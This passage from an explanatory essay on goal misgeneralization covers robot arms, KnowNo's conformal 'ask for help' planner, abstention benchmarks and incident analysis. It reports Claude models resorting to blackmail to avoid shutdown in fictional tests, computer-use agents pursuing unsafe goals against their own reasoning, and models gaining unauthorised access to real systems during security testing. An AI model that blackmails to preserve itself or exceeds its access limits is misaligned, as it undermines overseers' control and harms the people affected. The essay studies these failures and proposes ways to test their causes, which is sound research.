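The instruction can affect π0.5's arm movements directly, or indirectly by changing how the network processes the image. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, in 200 trials with moved objects. The arm reached the object 29 times with both routes open, 64 times with the direct route blocked, and never with the image route blocked. So the network was already using the image, but the direct route usually directed the arm back to the familiar place.

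In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. The two routes give the same result in those scenes, so training did almost nothing to favor one over the other.

The researchers used this to correct the robot without retraining it. If *v* is the movement that the network proposes, $v_g$ is the part that disappears when they block the image route, and $v_d$ is the part that disappears when they block the direct route, the corrected movement is

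$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

with *a* at 5 and *b* at 1. Suppose positive numbers point towards the moved object and negative ones towards its old place. The network proposes −0.4, but −0.6 without the image route and 0.1 without the direct route. Then $v_g$ is 0.2 and $v_d$ is −0.5, and the corrected movement is −0.4 + 1 + 0.5, or 1.1, which points to the object. On LIBERO-PRO's Object group with moved objects, this raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%.

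Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the system could achieve the intended goal after a little tuning. π0.5 meets this condition in many trials without any tuning. π0 might not, because blocking either route never made it reach the moved object. The same mistake can therefore come from a wrong goal in one arm and a missing capability in another.

π0.5 also did worse the further the researchers had moved the target. It reached every target moved by less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30, and 24% of those moved further. The closed-world explanation predicts such a decline, but underspecification can account for it too. An arm heading for the old place will end up near the object if the new place is close by, and its camera can guide it the rest of the way.

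Chen and colleagues' most effective remedy was to add demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes, and to train on matching pairs together. This is the robot equivalent of varying the coin's position. With a real arm and the total held at 400 demonstrations, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. In simulation, using more of the original demonstrations had not closed the gap.

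The added scenes also had to look different from the original ones. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored each scene from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, apparently because the robot could no longer match each scene to the right movement.

### A planner with an option for "not listed"

None of these arms could stop and ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that take spoken or written requests, which lets them do both. A language model plans what the robot should do, and a separate program carries out the plan.

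For each request, the language model proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a confidence between 0 and 1. The fifth option is a reject option, like those in open-set classifiers. It also addresses the weakness of agents that choose from a fixed list of goals, because a person can supply the right step if it is missing from the list.

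The remaining problem is how confident the model must be before the robot acts. KnowNo sets this threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns confidence scores of any quality into sets of answers with a guaranteed success rate:

1. Collect *N* example situations and label the right option in each. Record a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in that option, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
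2. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it $\hat q$.
3. In a new situation, keep every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$.
4. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

Suppose nine examples have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and a 20% failure rate is acceptable. Then (9 + 1) × 0.8 is 8, the eighth score is 0.70, and the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30. Someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. If the model's confidence is 0.50 for the plastic bowl, 0.35 for the metal one and less than 0.10 for everything else, both bowls stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If the confidence were 0.80 for plastic and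 0.12 for metal, it would go ahead with the plastic bowl.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples, its own score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions among them. The chance that it lands in one of the first eight is 80%, and in those cases the right option is in the set. In general,

$$P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

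where *C*(*x*) is the set of options kept in situation *x* and *y* is the right one. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. A poor model just produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

In a real kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the same language model planned correctly in 62%. In a longer task that involved sorting toy food, the robot met its 75% target but asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. It asked this often partly because the researchers deliberately made many of the requests ambiguous.

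The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, an assumption that a distribution shift breaks. Suppose an agent calibrates its threshold in CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the end. Running right is correct every time, and the model is nearly certain of it, so $\hat q$ might be 0.05, which sets the threshold at 0.95. Good performance in these levels therefore makes the agent less likely to ask. If the coin then moves and the model still gives "run to the end" a confidence of 0.97, only that option passes the threshold, and the agent runs past the coin without asking.

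Even without a distribution shift, the guarantee applies only on average. If the coin is moved in one situation in twenty and the acceptable failure rate is 15%, the agent can fail in all of those situations and still meet its target. Ordinary training can likewise produce an agent that fails on the rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

The option "not listed here" depends on the same confidence scores, and a model may choose it for irrelevant reasons. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it favoured the options labelled D and E over A and B, regardless of their content, and "not listed here" was labelled E. The system still met its target, but only by asking for help in 86% of trials.

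KnowNo also checks only the plan. Ren and colleagues assume that the language model receives a correct description of the objects and that the robot can carry out whatever the planner chooses. The planner could correctly choose "take the soup" while the arm reaches for where the soup used to be, and the calibration would not detect the mistake.

### Language models that go ahead anyway

A language model can decline to answer at any time, since it can output "I don't know" like any other text. This gives it a reject option that the CoinRun policy lacks, though the model doesn't always use it.

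*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with no known answer, missing information or a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were 24% worse on average, and they were worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training.

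One possible reason is that problems used to train reasoning usually have an answer, so a model that always answers earns as much reward as one that answers only when the question allows it. This would be a case of underspecification, but Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison can't confirm this explanation because it doesn't isolate the effect of the share of unanswerable problems in training.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Similarly, π0.5 located the moved object but reached elsewhere. Such systems seem to fail mainly at stopping once they have recognised a problem, so a better novelty detector may add little.

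Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, so they can do more damage than a chatbot when they continue with a task they should stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) defines "blind goal-directedness" as the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or reliable. The study tested nine leading models on 90 tasks and found consistently high rates of this behaviour. Some agents focused on how to carry out a request instead of whether they should, some acted against their own written reasoning, and some treated the fact that the user had asked as enough justification. Prompting the agents to consider the context or reflect before acting reduced the behaviour only somewhat.

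Smaller models looked safer in these tests only because they were less able to complete the harmful tasks. Shah and colleagues' agent that followed the anti-expert showed the same connection between competence and harm.

However, blind goal-directedness isn't always goal misgeneralization. An agent that carries out an unsafe request may be pursuing the goal the user gave it. The term "goal misgeneralization" fits better if the developers trained the agent to help within limits and it learned to complete requests regardless of those limits. To tell which happened, we would need to know what the agent's training rewarded, but the tests measured only its behaviour.

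These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. Newer evidence comes from Anthropic, which has tried to train one kind of bad behaviour out of its Claude models.

### Training on examples and training on reasons

Anthropic tests models in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in these tests.

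A model could get a perfect score on a test for misbehaviour by learning to behave well or by learning how to respond to that kind of test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models. Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training the model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas, which is much less like the test, cut the misbehaviour to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

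According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses without ethical deliberation reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding the deliberation reduced it to 3%. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test.

Underspecification is a natural explanation for Kutasov and colleagues' results. A thousand examples of a model declining to blackmail someone in an office fit "behave ethically", but they also fit "decline in scenes like this one", and more examples of the same kind would fit both too. Including the reasons the model declined makes the narrow reading fit less well, much as coins in slightly varied positions ruled out "run to the end". The results don't prove this explanation, because the kinds of training also differed in subject and style, not only in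 whether they included reasons.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different documents about their intended values and then put them through identical alignment training. Two such models could end up with different values. The alignment training was therefore consistent with more than one set of values, and the earlier documents helped determine which set a model learned. Similarly, Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first stage of training when the second stage didn't contradict them.

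Anthropic attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports. If so, the model learned blackmail from that text, and later training failed to remove it. This would still be a failure to generalise as intended, but unlike running right in CoinRun, blackmail would not be a proxy that reward had reinforced.

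### Incidents outside controlled tests

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

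Some of this looks like goal misgeneralization. A car that enters a closure is still driving competently, and a closure consists largely of familiar things, such as cones, signs and lanes, in an unusual arrangement. A traffic break could also look like a few slow cars that a driver would normally overtake. But these are guesses, because nobody outside the company can inspect how the cars were trained.

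Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that some of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

An agent that gains unauthorised access may have learned the goal "finish the task" when its developers meant "finish the task within the limits". But many different goals could produce the same behaviour in a single incident. The table lists several possible explanations and possible tests for each.

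| Possible explanation | For a car in a closure | For an agent that gains unauthorised access | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong goal | Keeping to the route outweighs avoiding closures | Finishing outweighs respecting limits | Make the limit clear and stopping easy, and see whether the behaviour continues |
| Failed recognition | The car doesn't identify the closure | The agent doesn't identify the system as off limits | Check whether the system's internal signals register it |
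| Unclear or wrong information | The map shows the road as open | The instructions don't say which systems are off limits | Correct the information and repeat |
| No good way to stop | Stopping on a freeway is dangerous | The agent has no way to report that the task can't be done | Add a safe way to stop and repeat |
| A mistake in the set-up | The car relies on a faulty sensor | The agent takes a real system for part of an exercise | Fix the set-up and repeat |

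Several of these explanations can be true of the same incident. For instance, the July incidents involved a set-up mistake, but this doesn't rule out that the models had also learned to push past limits.

Researchers could identify a proxy in the CoinRun experiments because they knew what the reward measured, knew that the coin had never moved in training, and could move it while keeping everything else the same. Incident reports offer neither this knowledge nor a controlled comparison. They also include only incidents that somebody noticed, and omit the road closures that cars avoided and the limits that agents respected.

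The companies are better placed to find the cause. Waymo could recreate a road closure in simulation and remove the cones, signs and police cars one at a time. Anthropic could give the same model the same task with a clearer instruction and a button for reporting that it is stuck. If the agent pressed the button, the likelier cause would be unclear instructions or the lack of a way to stop. If it exceeded its limits anyway, a wrong goal would become a more plausible explanation.
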